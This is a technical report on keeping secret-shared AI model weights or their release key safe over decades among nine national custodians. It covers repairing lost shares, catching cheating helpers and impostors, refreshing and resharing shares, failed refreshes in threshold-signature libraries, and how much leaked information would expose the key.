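All these sizes are negligible for a release key, so custodians should choose reduced enrolment, which is the simplest method because it needs only ordinary Shamir shares.

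For shared weights, the minimum-bandwidth code with eight helpers looks best if all eight are available, but one absent country stops the repair. Each helper sends a third of a terabyte, which takes about four days at 1 megabyte per second. If each country is reachable with probability 0.9, all eight are available only 43% of the time, at least seven 81% of the time, and at least six 96% of the time. These figures use Kacsmar and Stinson's assumption that custodians are available independently. That assumption is doubtful for governments because several might withdraw over the same dispute.

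The claimant can wait for an unreachable country to return, but a country that has lost its own share cannot help. With the 5% yearly loss rate and yearly repairs assumed in the comparison of thresholds, there is a 52% chance that the countries will find two or more shares missing at once at some point in ten years. The eight-helper code could not then repair any of them in the usual way. A seven-helper code fails only when three or more shares are missing, which has an 8% chance of happening over the same period. The lower risk seems worth the extra 0.8 TB of storage per country.

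If too few helpers are available for the low-traffic repair, custodians can use Huang and Bruck's approach, which works on any linear secret sharing scheme, including these codes. It needs only six intact shares to repair another, but it takes more traffic and requires the helpers to exchange data.

### Repairing damaged shares and encrypted files

A terabyte-sized share can also suffer partial damage, such as a few unreadable sectors on a drive. Lian, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Array codes with local properties*, developed codes for a modified version of Shamir's scheme that let a custodian repair such damage without help from the other custodians. One of their codes arranges data in columns of nine entries, in which entries 1, 4 and 7 add up to zero, as do entries 2, 5 and 8 and entries 3, 6 and 9. If one entry in a group of three is unreadable, the custodian can compute it from the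 other two. A custodian who has lost the whole share cannot repair it this way.

Custodians who split only the release key may still have a large file to repair. In Krawczyk's design, each of the nine countries stores a 167-gigabyte (GB) part of the encrypted weights. A country that loses its part could recalculate it by downloading six others, 1 TB in total. A minimum-storage code with eight helpers would reduce the download to 444 GB without making the parts larger. The code's leak does not matter here, because the cipher keeps the file secret.

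*Exact Storage–Repair-Bandwidth Tradeoff for (n, k, d = k) Exact-Repair Regenerating Codes* (Tian, 2026) proves the limit on such savings when the number of helpers equals the threshold. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the key argument. If a 1 TB encrypted file is split among nine countries and six of them help repair a lost part, parts of 167 GB require a download of 1 TB. Parts of 214 GB reduce the download to 429 GB, and parts of 286 GB reduce it to 286 GB. Known codes achieve all three combinations, and no code can download less for the same storage.

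Another paper, *Regenerating codes with minimal disk I/O cost achieving optimal tradeoff* (2026), describes codes that reduce how much data helpers have to read from their disks. The replacement part can differ from the lost one as long as the file stays recoverable. This is acceptable for an encrypted file, but the custodians would have to update any fingerprints they use to check the parts.

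## Checking a repair when someone may cheat

The proof that share repair is safe assumes that every custodian sends correct numbers, the claimant is who it says it is, and nobody else reads the messages. Custodians who split a release key because they distrust one another cannot rely on these assumptions. Cryptographic checks can catch a wrong number, but the helpers mostly have to identify the claimant by other means.

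### A helper that sends a wrong number

In the small example, custodian 4 should receive the sums 21, 9 and 7, from which it recovers its share, 6. If custodian 3 sends 9 instead of 7, custodian 4 stores 8 without noticing the error.

The error can spread. If custodian 4 later helps to repair someone else's share, it will pass the error on even if it follows the protocol. In the nine-country project, a hostile country could spoil every repair it took part in. After four spoilt repairs, only five correct shares would be left, one too few to decrypt the weights, and the victims would not know that their shares were wrong.

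The public commitments made when the shares were created prevent this. Anyone can use them to calculate the public value of custodian 4's share, which is 13⁶ = 89. Custodian 4 calculates 13⁸ = 113, sees that the two values differ and rejects the result.

This check does not show who cheated. Custodian 4 has received 21, 9 and 9. Custodian 3 may have falsified its sum, or custodian 2 may have sent custodian 3 a 5 instead of a 3, in which case custodian 3 added its numbers honestly and got 9.

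Custodian 4 can discard the result and try again with a different group of helpers. In the nine-country project, if one of the eight possible helpers is cheating, seven of the 28 possible groups of six exclude it. If two are cheating, only one group excludes both, and if three are cheating, every group includes at least one of them.

The claimant also needs a reliable copy of the public values, since it may have lost its own copy along with its share. If custodian 3 supplied both the false sum and the list, it could write 113 in place of 89, and the wrong share would pass the check. To get 113, it would only need to multiply 89 by 13², which it could do without knowing custodian 4's share. In the scheme by Herzberg and colleagues, every custodian stores the public values of all the shares. The custodians regularly exchange signed copies and accept the version that most of them hold. This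 also reveals which custodians have lost or damaged shares.

Custodians who use Pedersen's commitments have to repair the claimant's extra number as well as its share. The check then depends on the discrete logarithm problem still being hard on the day of the repair, which may be decades after the dealer created the shares.

### Finding out who cheated

Herzberg and colleagues also extended their repair method to deal with dishonest helpers. In the original method, each helper disguises its share with points on random polynomials that equal zero at the claimant's position. In the extended version, helpers must also prove that they did this correctly. The paper omits the full protocol for lack of space, but the same kind of commitments would work as follows in the small example.

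Suppose the three helpers' polynomials add up to 11 + x + x², which is zero at position 4 because 11 + 4 + 16 = 31. The helpers publish commitments to their polynomials, and anyone can use these to calculate the public values of the disguises:

| Helper | Share | Disguise | Number sent | Public value of share | Public value of disguise | Product of public values (mod 311) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
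| 1 | 15 | 13 | 28 | 121 | 32 | 140 |
| 2 | 2 | 17 | 19 | 169 | 234 | 49 |
| 3 | 30 | 23 | 22 | 24 | 300 | 47 |

Custodian 4 raises 13 to the power of each number it receives and compares the result with the last column. If custodian 3 sends 24 instead of 22, custodian 4 gets 168 instead of 47 and knows that custodian 3's number is wrong. The correct numbers recover the share: 28 − 3·19 + 3·22 = 37 = 6 (mod 31).

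A helper could also send another helper a wrong point. The recipient would notice, but the others couldn't tell whether its complaint was true. Herzberg and colleagues explain how to settle such disputes when custodians refresh their shares. Custodians send all messages publicly in encrypted form. A custodian accused of sending a wrong number reveals the number and the randomness used to encrypt it. The others repeat the encryption, compare the result with the public message and check the number against the commitments. They then know whether the accused or the accuser lied.

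Public messages, however, let any outsider record the whole repair and wait for a way to break the encryption. Custodians can avoid this by delivering the numbers by hand, but without a public record, they can settle a dispute only if each sender signs what it hands over.

The guarantee also requires an honest majority. Herzberg and colleagues allow fewer than half of the custodians to be faulty, including any that have only lost their shares, and set the threshold one above the maximum number of faulty custodians. With nine custodians, that means at most four can be faulty and the threshold is five, so the theorem does not cover Forethought's six-of-nine rule. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* explains that most research assumes an honest majority because this makes it possible to guarantee that a protocol finishes. With a higher threshold, custodians can still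 detect cheating and stop, but the claimant may not get its share back.

*Asynchronous Verifiable and Complete Secret Sharing* (2026), a survey of protocols for creating shares, also distinguishes between detecting a faulty dealer and finishing despite one. Some of these protocols run their more demanding steps only when somebody complains. Custodians could likewise start with reduced enrolment and, only if the result fails the check, switch to a method that identifies cheats.

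Protection against cheats with unlimited computing power is much more demanding. Nojoumian describes one such scheme, which D'Arco and Stinson published in 2002. Each share is a polynomial instead of a single number, and the threshold must be less than a quarter of the number of custodians, so a threshold of six requires at least 25 custodians.

Custodians could build on existing protocols and software. *A Share-Correctable Protocol for the Shamir Threshold Scheme* (Tso, Miao and colleagues, 2005) describes a way for participants to detect and correct faulty shares without the dealer. *Platform for Robust Threshold Cryptography* (Resch, 2019) presents PROTECT, free software from an IBM-led project. PROTECT can recover shares even if some participants behave arbitrarily.

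All of this adds little overhead for a release key. If the custodians split the weights instead of a release key, a threshold of six would require six commitments for each of the 31 billion blocks in a 1-terabyte (TB) file. At 32 bytes each, the commitments would fill 6 TB.

Pieces of an encrypted file are easier to check because they do not have to stay secret. *Asynchronous Verifiable Information Dispersal with Low Space and Communication Complexity* (2026) describes a storage method in which each helper attaches a proof to the data it sends, so the recipient can discard anything false. Storing a 1 TB file across nine sites would take 3 TB in total, twice as much as with Krawczyk's design. Repairing one site's part would require sending about 0.5 TB plus the proofs.

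### An impostor who asks for a share

A custodian that falsely reports a loss gains nothing from the enrolment protocol, because it only gets back the share it already has. By contrast, if a dealer issues a new share after each loss, a dishonest participant could keep asking for new shares until it could recover the secret alone, as Veitch (2022) points out in *Contextualizing Alternative Models of Secret Sharing*.

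An outsider who poses as a custodian and fools the helpers receives a genuine share. The commitments don't reveal the fraud because the share is correct, and the real custodian may notice nothing because it still has its own copy. Someone who posed as six of the nine countries in turn could decrypt the weights without breaking into any vault. Offering repair therefore creates a new way to steal shares, and its safety depends on how carefully the helpers check the claimant's identity.

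Digital signatures solve only part of the problem. A custodian that has lost its share in a fire may well have lost its signing key too, and an intruder may have copied the key. Falk, Noble and Rabin, in *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication*, warn that an intruder who has a participant's long-term keys can go on impersonating it and reading its messages. They suggest keeping the signing key in a device that signs messages but never reveals the key, such as a YubiKey or the secure chip in a phone. An intruder can then misuse the device only while controlling the custodian's system.

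In Herzberg and colleagues' design, each custodian regularly replaces its key and signs the new one with the old. If a thief announces a rival key, the others see two validly signed announcements and know there has been a break-in. But a custodian that has lost its key cannot sign a new one, so somebody has to vouch for it. The system's managers do this by installing the correct public keys after a restart. If a group of governments appointed such a manager, one party would decide who receives shares. It would be safer for each of the six helpers to confirm the claim itself, for example through its own embassy in the claimant's country.

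People who lose a phone face the same problem. *Kintsugi* (Ma and Kleppmann, 2025) compared ways of regaining access to encrypted accounts and found that none of the services that rely on a user's contacts could withstand social engineering, in which an attacker tricks the contacts into helping. Apple's iCloud has a waiting period during which the real owner can object, but this works only if the owner sees the warning. A waiting period would suit custodians better than phone owners, since archive repairs are rarely urgent and a government is easier to reach than someone who has lost a phone.

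In Kintsugi, Ma and Kleppmann's own protocol, the user encrypts a backup with a key that depends on both a password and a secret number. Several computers, called recovery nodes, hold Shamir shares of that number. Contacts do not have to judge whether a request is genuine.

Kintsugi uses elliptic curves, but the small example can show the idea. Suppose the secret number is 7, the shares are the same as before and the password translates into 20. The encryption key is then 20⁷ = 195 (mod 311). The user's new device recovers it like this:

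1. For each node, the device raises 20 to a different random power and sends the result. If the power for node 1 is 2, it sends 20² = 89.
2. Each node raises the number it receives to the power of its share. Node 1 has the share 15 and returns 89¹⁵ = 140.
3. The device cancels out its random powers. This leaves 20¹⁵ = 105 from node 1, 20² = 89 from node 2 and 20³⁰ = 140 from node 3.
4. The device combines these using the usual multipliers, 3, −3 and 1, as exponents: 105³ · 89⁻³ · 140 = 195.

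The nodes do not learn the password, and the device does not learn the secret number. A wrong password produces a useless key, and each new guess requires another request to the nodes, so they can limit the number of attempts. At ten attempts a day, trying half of one million possible passwords would take 137 years. But an attacker who stole enough of the nodes' shares could try them all on a computer without contacting the nodes.

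The limit on attempts is hard to set because an attacker can get around a limit per internet address by using many addresses, and can use up the real owner's quota if the limit is per user. The prototype assumes that the nodes follow the protocol. When decryption fails, the user cannot tell whether the password was wrong or a node sent a false reply.

A custodian could use Kintsugi to back up its own share, but it would have to remember the password for decades, and Kintsugi can't recover the share if the password is lost. Face-to-face identification seems more reliable for governments, which lose passphrases when staff leave but can easily meet in person.

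### Messages that someone records or alters

Stinson and Wei assume secure channels between every pair of participants. If these are ordinary encrypted connections, a repair is only computationally secure, because anyone who breaks the encryption can read the sums sent to the claimant and recover the claimant's share.

Hand-delivered messages and one-time pads avoid this weakness, but a pad hides a number without protecting it from changes. If a pad works by adding a random number modulo 31, someone who intercepts the message can add 2 to it without being able to read it. The claimant's share will then be wrong by 2, just as if a helper had lied. The comparison with the public value also catches this, but the claimant may then suspect an honest helper.

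### What the FROST library checks

The Zcash Foundation, a non-profit that supports the cryptocurrency Zcash, publishes software for FROST, a method for signing messages with a key that several people hold in shares. Its frost-core library divides the enrolment protocol into three parts: each helper splits its number, each helper adds up what it has received, and the claimant adds up the helpers' sums.

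In version 3.0.0, the first part stops with an error if there are fewer helpers than the threshold, or if the list of helpers contains a duplicate or omits the helper running it. The second part has no such checks. The third accepts any number of sums, so a claimant who enters five sums instead of six gets a wrong share without a warning.

The third part also does not compare the rebuilt share with the claimant's public value, although it receives that value in the group's package of public information. Instead, it calculates a new public value from the rebuilt share, so even a wrong share gets a matching public value. A programmer could add the missing comparison in a few lines of code.

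The module's instructions leave it to the participants to "agree somehow" on the helpers and the claimant. All the helpers must use the same list of helpers and the same claimant, because their multipliers depend on both. The instructions also suggest that any helper could provide the public information, which is unsafe if that helper may be dishonest. They do not mention checking the claimant's identity or encrypting the messages.

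Encryption is easy to overlook because FROST signing does not need it. The draft standard requires only that participants can tell who sent each message. Programmers who reuse their signing connections for a repair could therefore expose the share to anyone listening.

Relying on encrypted connections adds fairly little long-term risk for a signing key, because the matching public key is usually published and anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can calculate the signing key from it. Pedersen's commitments don't expose a release key in this way, so a recording of the encrypted repair traffic could become the easiest way to attack that key.

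The security firm NCC Group audited version 0.6.0 of the library in summer 2023. According to *Zcash FROST Security Assessment* (Bottinelli, Pornin and Sohl, 2023), three consultants spent 25 person-days on the audit, including a retest. They reported eight findings: three of medium severity, three of low severity and two informational. In the retest, they confirmed that the developers had fixed all eight.

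The auditors examined at least some of the repair code, since one informational finding was that an empty list of helpers could crash the program in the first part of a repair. They did not mention the missing comparison at the end of a repair in any of their eight findings. They compared the library with the FROST paper and draft standard, but the repair module follows the survey by Laing and Stinson.

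Bottinelli and colleagues did notice a similar weakness in the function that reassembles a complete key. That function returned a wrong key if it received too few shares. The developers added an error message there, but the last part of the repair module still has no equivalent check. The module has also changed since the audit, so custodians would need a new review of the repair code before using it.

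## Replacing all shares when one may have been stolen

Repair restores a share's old value, so any copy held by a thief or finder still works afterwards. Stealing shares from six countries at once may be too hard, but an attacker can collect them one at a time for as long as the archive lasts.

In 1995, Herzberg and colleagues studied an attacker who breaks into one site, is removed, and then breaks into the next, keeping everything copied so far.

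### New shares for the same secret

Herzberg and colleagues call changing the secret itself the natural defence, but some secrets cannot change. Their examples include medical records and Coca-Cola's formula, and the weights of a frozen model belong on the same list. For these they proposed refresh, which replaces every share and keeps the secret:

1. Each contributor draws a random polynomial of degree t−1 whose constant term is zero.
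2. It sends every other custodian the value of this polynomial at that custodian's position, and keeps the value at its own.
3. Each custodian adds all these values to its old share. The total is its new share.
4. Each custodian erases its old share and the values it added.

In the 1995 version every custodian contributes. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* proves that t contributors are enough, since fewer than t are corrupt and at least one polynomial therefore stays unknown to the attackers. Suppose that custodians 1, 2 and 3 draw 6x + 3x², 20x + 2x² and 10x + x²:

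| | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 | Custodian 3 | Custodian 4 | Custodian 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 15 | 2 | 30 | 6 | 23 |
| Value from custodian 1 | 9 | 24 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Value from custodian 2 | 22 | 17 | 16 | 19 | 26 |
| Value from custodian 3 | 11 | 24 | 8 | 25 | 13 |
| New share (mod 31) | 26 | 5 | 6 | 29 | 12 |

The new shares lie on the parabola 7 + 8x + 11x². Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can still recover the secret with the usual multipliers: 3·26 − 3·5 + 6 = 69 = 7 (mod 31).

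Suppose a thief copies custodian 1's share before the refresh and custodian 2's and 3's shares after it, obtaining 15, 5 and 6. Combining them gives 3·15 − 3·5 + 6 = 36, which leaves remainder 5, the wrong secret. Even two old shares and two new ones reveal nothing about the secret, because exactly one old parabola and one new parabola fit each candidate secret.

The attacker now has to steal t shares between one refresh and the next. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. With a weekly refresh, the attacker has one week to steal enough shares instead of five years. If an intruder is inside a custodian's system during a refresh, that custodian counts as compromised in both the period before the refresh and the period after it.

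Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the nine countries has a 5% chance per year of losing a copy of its share to the same thief without noticing. After ten years, the thief has about a 10% chance of holding at least six shares. If the countries refresh every year, that chance falls to about one in 87,000. Both figures assume that the thefts are independent, though a determined state would try hard to make them correlated.

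That assumption failed badly in a recent theft. Chainflip, the company whose key generation code passed Trail of Bits' check, lost about $12.6 million in cryptocurrency on 21 November 2026. According to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which draws on the company's own report, the attacker had registered as a participant only the day before. A flaw in a networking library then let the attacker run code on other participants' machines and extract their key shares within about a day, too quickly for a weekly refresh to protect them.

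### Checking and protecting the refresh

A dishonest contributor could draw a polynomial whose constant term is not zero. If custodian 3 used 1 + 10x + x², every new share would be 1 higher than it should be. The shares would still fit one parabola, but the secret would have become 8. Public commitments prevent this. The commitment to a constant term of zero is 13⁰ = 1, so the other custodians reject any contributor whose first commitment is not 1. They can then update the public values of all the shares by multiplication, without learning anyone's new share.

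The messages need as much protection as repair messages do. Someone who stole custodian 4's old share, 6, and later decrypts the three numbers sent to it, 10, 19 and 25, can calculate its new share, 29. A thief who recorded the traffic can therefore undo a refresh years later. With six contributors, the nine-country project would need 48 messages. For a release key, these would total about 1.5 kilobytes, and diplomats could carry them by hand. For shares of a 1-terabyte (TB) weight file, they would total 48 TB, more than twice as much as repairing one share with reduced enrolment would require.

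Herzberg and colleagues already combined refresh with repair. In each update, the custodians first renew their communication keys, then find and repair any lost or damaged shares, and finally refresh. Repair comes before refresh because a custodian needs a correct old share to add the new values to. This order also means a stray copy of a repaired share is useful only until the refresh that follows.

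Their design is better used as a starting point than copied unchanged, because Nikov, Nikova and Preneel later reported attacks on existing schemes of this type and modified the schemes to resist them.

### Handing the secret to new custodians

Over several decades, some custodians will leave and others will join. Having each departing custodian give its share to its successor can let an attacker recover the secret, as Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) explains. In its example, three of five shares recover the secret, and an attacker can control two members of the old group and two of the new one. The attacker takes the shares of old members 1 and 2. Old member 3, who is honest, then passes its share to a successor the attacker controls. The attacker now has the three shares it needs, although it never controlled more than two members of either group.

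Resharing avoids this by giving the new group fresh shares. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3, with their refreshed shares 26, 5 and 6, want to hand the secret to four new organisations so that any two can recover it. The custodians multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1 respectively. Modulo 31, this gives 16, 16 and 6, which add up to the secret, 7. Each custodian hides its product as the constant term of a random line, say 16 + 10x, 16 + 4x and 6 + 20x, and sends each organisation a different point on it. Each organisation adds up the three values it receives, which gives the four new shares 10, 13, 16 and 19. These lie on the line 7 + 3x, so any two organisations can recover the 7, but nobody has calculated it during the resharing.

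An old custodian could hide a number other than its product. *Pivot* (2026), a protocol for keys that servers use jointly, points out that all the new shares would still be consistent, but with a different secret, so it requires a proof linking each new polynomial to the old share. In the small example, the public values provide this link. Custodian 3's multiplier is 1, so its first commitment must equal the public value of its share, 13⁶ = 89.

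*CHURP*, by Maram, Zhang and colleagues (2019), is a protocol for groups whose members change often. During a handover, an attacker may control members of both the old and new groups, who together could hold more shares than the threshold. CHURP therefore raises the threshold during the handover, from three to five in a group of five, and lowers it afterwards. It also reduces traffic for large groups, but this hardly matters for nine countries with a 32-byte key. CHURP requires the corrupt members to be a minority of each group, which limits the threshold to five of nine. Its published code is a research prototype "not meant for deployment". In *Long Live The Honey Badger*, Yurek, Xiang and colleagues argue that earlier protocols of this kind handle faults badly, and offer one that does not depend on messages arriving on time.

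Removing a custodian is simpler. According to *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, the others run an ordinary refresh and give the departing member no new share. In Forethought's project, any six countries could use this to expel the other three, even if one of those was the United States. Once the six had erased their own old shares, the expelled countries' shares would be useless in any later decryption. But all six would then have to agree to release the weights, and losing even one share would leave too few to decrypt them.

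### Old shares that nobody erased

The old shares can still recover the secret after a refresh. In the small example, 15, 2 and 30 will always recover 7. A refresh protects the secret only because the custodians erase most of the old shares.

Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* illustrates this with three people, any two of whom can use a key. Alice and Bob remove Eve and bring in Carol. Eve keeps her old share, which is useless to her if Alice and Bob have both deleted their old shares. But if Bob secretly keeps his, he and Eve can still use the key, and neither Alice nor Carol can stop them.

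In a six-of-nine scheme, the countries must erase every copy of at least four old shares, because any six that remain are enough to reconstruct the secret. Erasing a share doesn't help if a thief has a copy of it. If a thief has copied two shares, at least four of the other seven countries must erase theirs.

No country can prove to the others that it has destroyed its old share. Six current custodians gain nothing by pooling old shares, since their new ones already open the archive. The danger is that a thief or an expelled member collects the old shares that remain. Many will have been left behind innocently, on a forgotten backup tape or in a sealed envelope in a former official's safe. People guard old shares less carefully once they believe them to be worthless. Custodians can reduce the risk by keeping each share on a single device that they can destroy in front of the others, but they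 then have no backup and must rely on repair if a share is lost.

### When a refresh stops halfway

Erasing old shares too early is also dangerous. Suppose the connection fails during a refresh, after four of the nine countries have switched to new shares and erased their old ones. The other five still have old shares, and neither group has the six shares it needs. The release key is lost, even though all nine countries have a share and none of them cheated.

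A five-of-nine scheme would survive this accident, since one of the two groups must have at least five members. More generally, one group always has enough shares if n is at least 2t−1, the size that Shamir recommended for other reasons. A six-of-nine scheme does not meet this condition.

An attacker can also cause the split deliberately. *Multiple Bugs in Multi-Party Computation* (Shlomovits and Aumasson, 2020) describes such an attack on software for protecting cryptocurrency and calls it "Forget-and-Forgive". Its example uses three shares that add up to the key. Say the shares are 20, 12 and 6, so the key is 7 modulo 31. The third holder, the attacker, is supposed to send 9 to the first holder and −9 to the second, which would change both shares but not the total. It sends the correct 9 to the first holder, who stores 29 and deletes 20. It sends the second an invalid value, so the second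 holder rejects the refresh and keeps 12. The three shares now add up to 16, and only the attacker knows the 9 needed to recover the key, so it can demand a ransom for it.

The attacker needs to control only one participant. *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021) reports that, in some cases, an outsider who can corrupt selected network messages can also carry out the attack. The flaw was in the resharing part of tss-lib, a widely copied software library for threshold signatures. The fix, described in the maintainers' release note (BNB Chain, *tss-lib v1.1.0*), adds a final round in which the new members send acknowledgements, and nobody saves anything until all of them have arrived.

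Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) found that this round can make things worse. In its example, A, B, C and D hold a key that any three of them can use, and want to add E. At the end, E sends an acknowledgement to A and B but a refusal to C and D. A and B keep their new shares and discard the old ones, while C and D keep their old shares and discard the new ones. Each pair is then one share short of the three it needs, and only E can supply the share that A and B lack.

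The acknowledgements help only if everyone is guaranteed to receive the same ones. Cryptographers call this guarantee reliable or robust broadcast. Sending each participant a separate message does not provide it. AnvoIO's *tss-lib*, a small fork of the same library, leaves broadcast to the programmer, and its README suggests that participants compare hashes of what they received. The maintainers of this fork fixed an authentication bypass in its resharing code in July 2026.

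Later changes can easily break a working remedy. Thesis, a company that maintained another offshoot, fixed an unrelated flaw by adding a check to the final round. Hess (2023), in *Thesis tss-lib BitForge Remediation*, found that this undermined the original protection, because participants could again fail while they were supposed to be confirming success. Thesis added another confirmation round, but Hess noted that ruling out the problem in general requires full Byzantine consensus, a procedure by which all honest participants reach the same decision even if some others lie.

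The refresh in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* works with any threshold, including six of nine, but its proof allows some honest custodians to finish while others abort. Custodians who use it therefore still have to agree separately on when to erase their old shares.

Governments can do this more easily than computers on a network. Nine delegations in one room can check their new shares against the public values, sign a sheet of paper, and erase their old shares only after all nine have signed. A hostile delegation could refuse to sign, but everyone would still have a working old share, and the others could refresh again without that delegation.

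### Refreshing while some custodians are away

Sometimes not all nine countries can attend. Suppose only six do, and they refresh their shares and erase the old ones. If one new share is then lost before the other three countries get theirs, the key is destroyed, because the five new shares and three old ones that remain are too few of either kind to recover it.

*Refresh When You Wake Up* (Kondi, Magri and colleagues, 2019) studies how offline devices could catch up later by themselves. The researchers wanted any t participants to be able to refresh the shares, even if only one of them is honest. In their slides for *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, they define "unanimous erasure", the property that prevents the split, as requiring that the honest participants either all move to the new shares or all keep the old ones.

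There is an efficient solution for a threshold of two. The two participants who are present send the update privately, and everyone applies it only after a matching signature that the two must produce together appears on a public ledger. An absent device checks the ledger when it wakes up to determine whether to apply the update. In tests with two existing signature protocols, this increased computation by 14% and 24% and added less than 200 bytes to the messages.

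They proved that no such protocol exists for higher thresholds. In a three-of-four scheme where the fourth custodian is away, two of the three who attend may be dishonest, so the remaining one's records must be enough for the fourth to catch up. An intruder who copied those records and the fourth custodian's old data before being removed can then also calculate the fourth custodian's new share. With two more stolen shares, the intruder can reconstruct the secret. This cannot happen with a threshold of two, because the proof assumes that the intruder controls only one participant at a time.

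The nine countries, with a threshold of six, therefore can't rely on absent members to update their shares alone. The six who attend can treat an absent country's share as lost and repair it in person when the country returns. Until then, everyone should keep the old shares.

### When to repair, refresh or change the key

For a six-of-nine scheme that splits a release key, these sources suggest the following rule:

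| What has happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| A share is gone and the custodians are sure that nobody can read it, for example because witnesses saw the device destroyed | Repair |
| A share is missing, or somebody may have copied up to five shares since the last refresh | Repair any missing shares, then refresh |
| A custodian leaves or the others stop trusting it | Refresh without it, or reshare to a new group |
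| Outsiders' copies of shares, plus old shares that custodians may not have erased, could add up to six of the same generation | New key and re-encryption |
| A software flaw or a leak may have exposed the key itself | New key and re-encryption |

A forgotten passphrase belongs in the first row if the custodian still has the device and destroys it, while a share obtained by an impostor who falsely claimed a loss belongs in the second. Since most thefts go unnoticed, custodians should also refresh the shares on a schedule. Once a year seems reasonable for an unused archive, because every refresh brings all the shares out of storage and risks a split.

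Refreshing the shares cannot help in the last two rows because it keeps the same secret, which the thief may already know. When researchers published a way to extract keys from two popular threshold signature schemes, Ledger's *Alpha-Rays* (2021) advised users of vulnerable software to create new wallets, which gives them new keys.

Re-encrypting the weights normally means decrypting them first, so one machine would hold the whole model. The custodians can avoid this by encrypting the encrypted file again with a second key, as in the double encryption described earlier. They then have to keep shares of both keys, since losing either key would make the weights unrecoverable. They also have to destroy every copy of the file that has only the first layer of encryption. If the thief already has such a copy and the first key, or has already decrypted the file, re-encryption is too late to protect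 the weights. Custodians who split the weights themselves, rather than a key, do not have this option, because six stolen shares of the same generation are enough to reconstruct the model.

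## Storing and computing with shares on real hardware

Shamir's proof assumes that an attacker sees a share completely or not at all. But a processor's running time and power consumption vary slightly with the numbers it handles, so someone who measures them may learn a little about a share without stealing it. If an attacker measured the processors of all nine custodians, the proof would no longer apply, even though the attacker would not have a single complete share.

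### When every share leaks a little

The damage depends partly on the arithmetic. In the small example, custodians 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by multiplying their shares by public multipliers and adding the products 14, 25 and 30. In binary these are 01110, 11001 and 11110.

Some software uses a binary field, in which addition works digit by digit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. The three products would then add up to 01001. An attacker who learned only the last digit of each product (0, 1 and 0) would know that the last digit of the secret was 1. One leaked bit per share reveals one bit of the secret, however many custodians there are.

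Arithmetic modulo a prime disturbs this pattern. The products add up to 69, and subtracting 31 twice gives the secret, 7. Since 31 is odd, each subtraction switches the total between even and odd. Custodians 2, 4 and 5 have the products 17, 1 and 20, whose last digits suggest an even secret. But the total is 38, and subtracting 31 once gives 7, which is odd. An attacker who sees only the last digits does not know how many subtractions to allow for.

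Many programs that split a key byte by byte use a binary field. But Pedersen's commitments require a prime modulus, so custodians who use them already get arithmetic that is more resistant to leaks. Resistance also depends on the shares' positions on the polynomial. *Security of Shamir's Secret-sharing against Physical Bit Leakage* shows how to identify positions vulnerable to a leak of the last digit, and recommends a modulus and positions that resist it.

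### How much would have to leak

Research on data storage revealed the most striking leak. A Reed-Solomon code protects a file by storing points on a polynomial, as Shamir's scheme does, where the secret is the point at zero. *Repairing Reed-Solomon Codes* (Guruswami and Wootters, 2015) studies how few bits the other sites must send to restore a lost point. If a method can restore the point at zero from a few bits of each share, an attacker who obtains those bits can use it to steal the secret.

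In a binary field with a share at every possible position, one bit from each share is enough to recover the secret if the threshold is at most half the number of positions. For a one-byte secret, this applies with 255 custodians and a threshold of up to 128. An attacker then needs 255 bits, compared with the 1,024 bits in 128 complete shares.

This result does not threaten a six-of-nine scheme. With a 256-bit key shared in one piece, it would take 2²⁵⁶ − 1 custodians to fill every position. If the dealer splits the key byte by byte instead, nine custodians fill only nine of the 255 positions.

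With nine custodians, the shares must leak at least 64 bits each on average, or 576 in total. This is because any five complete shares reveal nothing about the release key, so the leaks from the other four must contain all 256 bits of it, whichever four they are. Guruswami and Wootters quote a general bound on repair that gives the same figure.

An attacker could obtain fewer bits and search through the remaining keys. Trying 2⁹⁶ keys would take about 2,500 years at a billion billion keys per second, and the attacker would still need an average of 40 bits per share. The protection is much weaker if the attacker has already stolen five shares. Any one of the other four then determines the key, so 160 bits from it would be enough for the same search.

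Leaks can also add up, because a device may reveal different bits of a share each time it uses that share. Ten repairs that each leaked four new bits would leak 40 bits in total. Refreshing the shares makes the attacker start again, but anything the earlier leaks revealed about the key itself stays valid.

### What the recent theorems cover

Cryptographers usually require a stricter guarantee. An attacker who names two possible secrets and receives a few bits of every share should do almost no better than guessing which secret the dealer shared. In 2018, Benhamouda, Degwekar, Ishai and Rabin proved that Shamir's scheme modulo a prime meets this standard when one bit leaks from each share and the threshold is at least 0.907 times the number of custodians. *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that others had lowered this figure to 0.668 by 2025.

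Six of nine is 0.667, just below the required figure. Nguyen then lowered that figure to slightly below one half, and *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) lowered it to 0.489.

These proofs still do not cover nine countries, because they hold only when the number of custodians, n, is "sufficiently large". Another of Nguyen's theorems, for leaks of several bits, shows how large n may need to be. When the threshold is two thirds of n, it guarantees resistance to leaks of log₂(n)/144 bits per share, rounded down. That is zero bits for nine custodians, and one bit would require 2¹⁴⁴ custodians.

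With few custodians, leaking one bit per share can break the strict guarantee. Suppose each of six devices reveals only whether its product is less than a twelfth of the modulus. If all six products are, they add up to less than half the modulus, so the key must lie in the lower half of its range. This happens for about one key in three million. Cryptographers would count that as a failure, but the attacker has gained only one bit of a 256-bit key.

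Leaking a few more bits per share always breaks the guarantee. *Scale, Round, Break* (Boudgoust and Simkin, 2026) describes an attack that works for any modulus, however large, and needs about log₂ t bits of each share, plus a constant. It uses rounded values of the numbers instead of their last digits. Measured in eighths of 31, the products 14, 25 and 30 are roughly 4, 6 and 8. These add up to 18, and subtracting 8 twice leaves 2, so the secret is near two eighths of 31. Allowing for rounding, it lies between 2 and 13.

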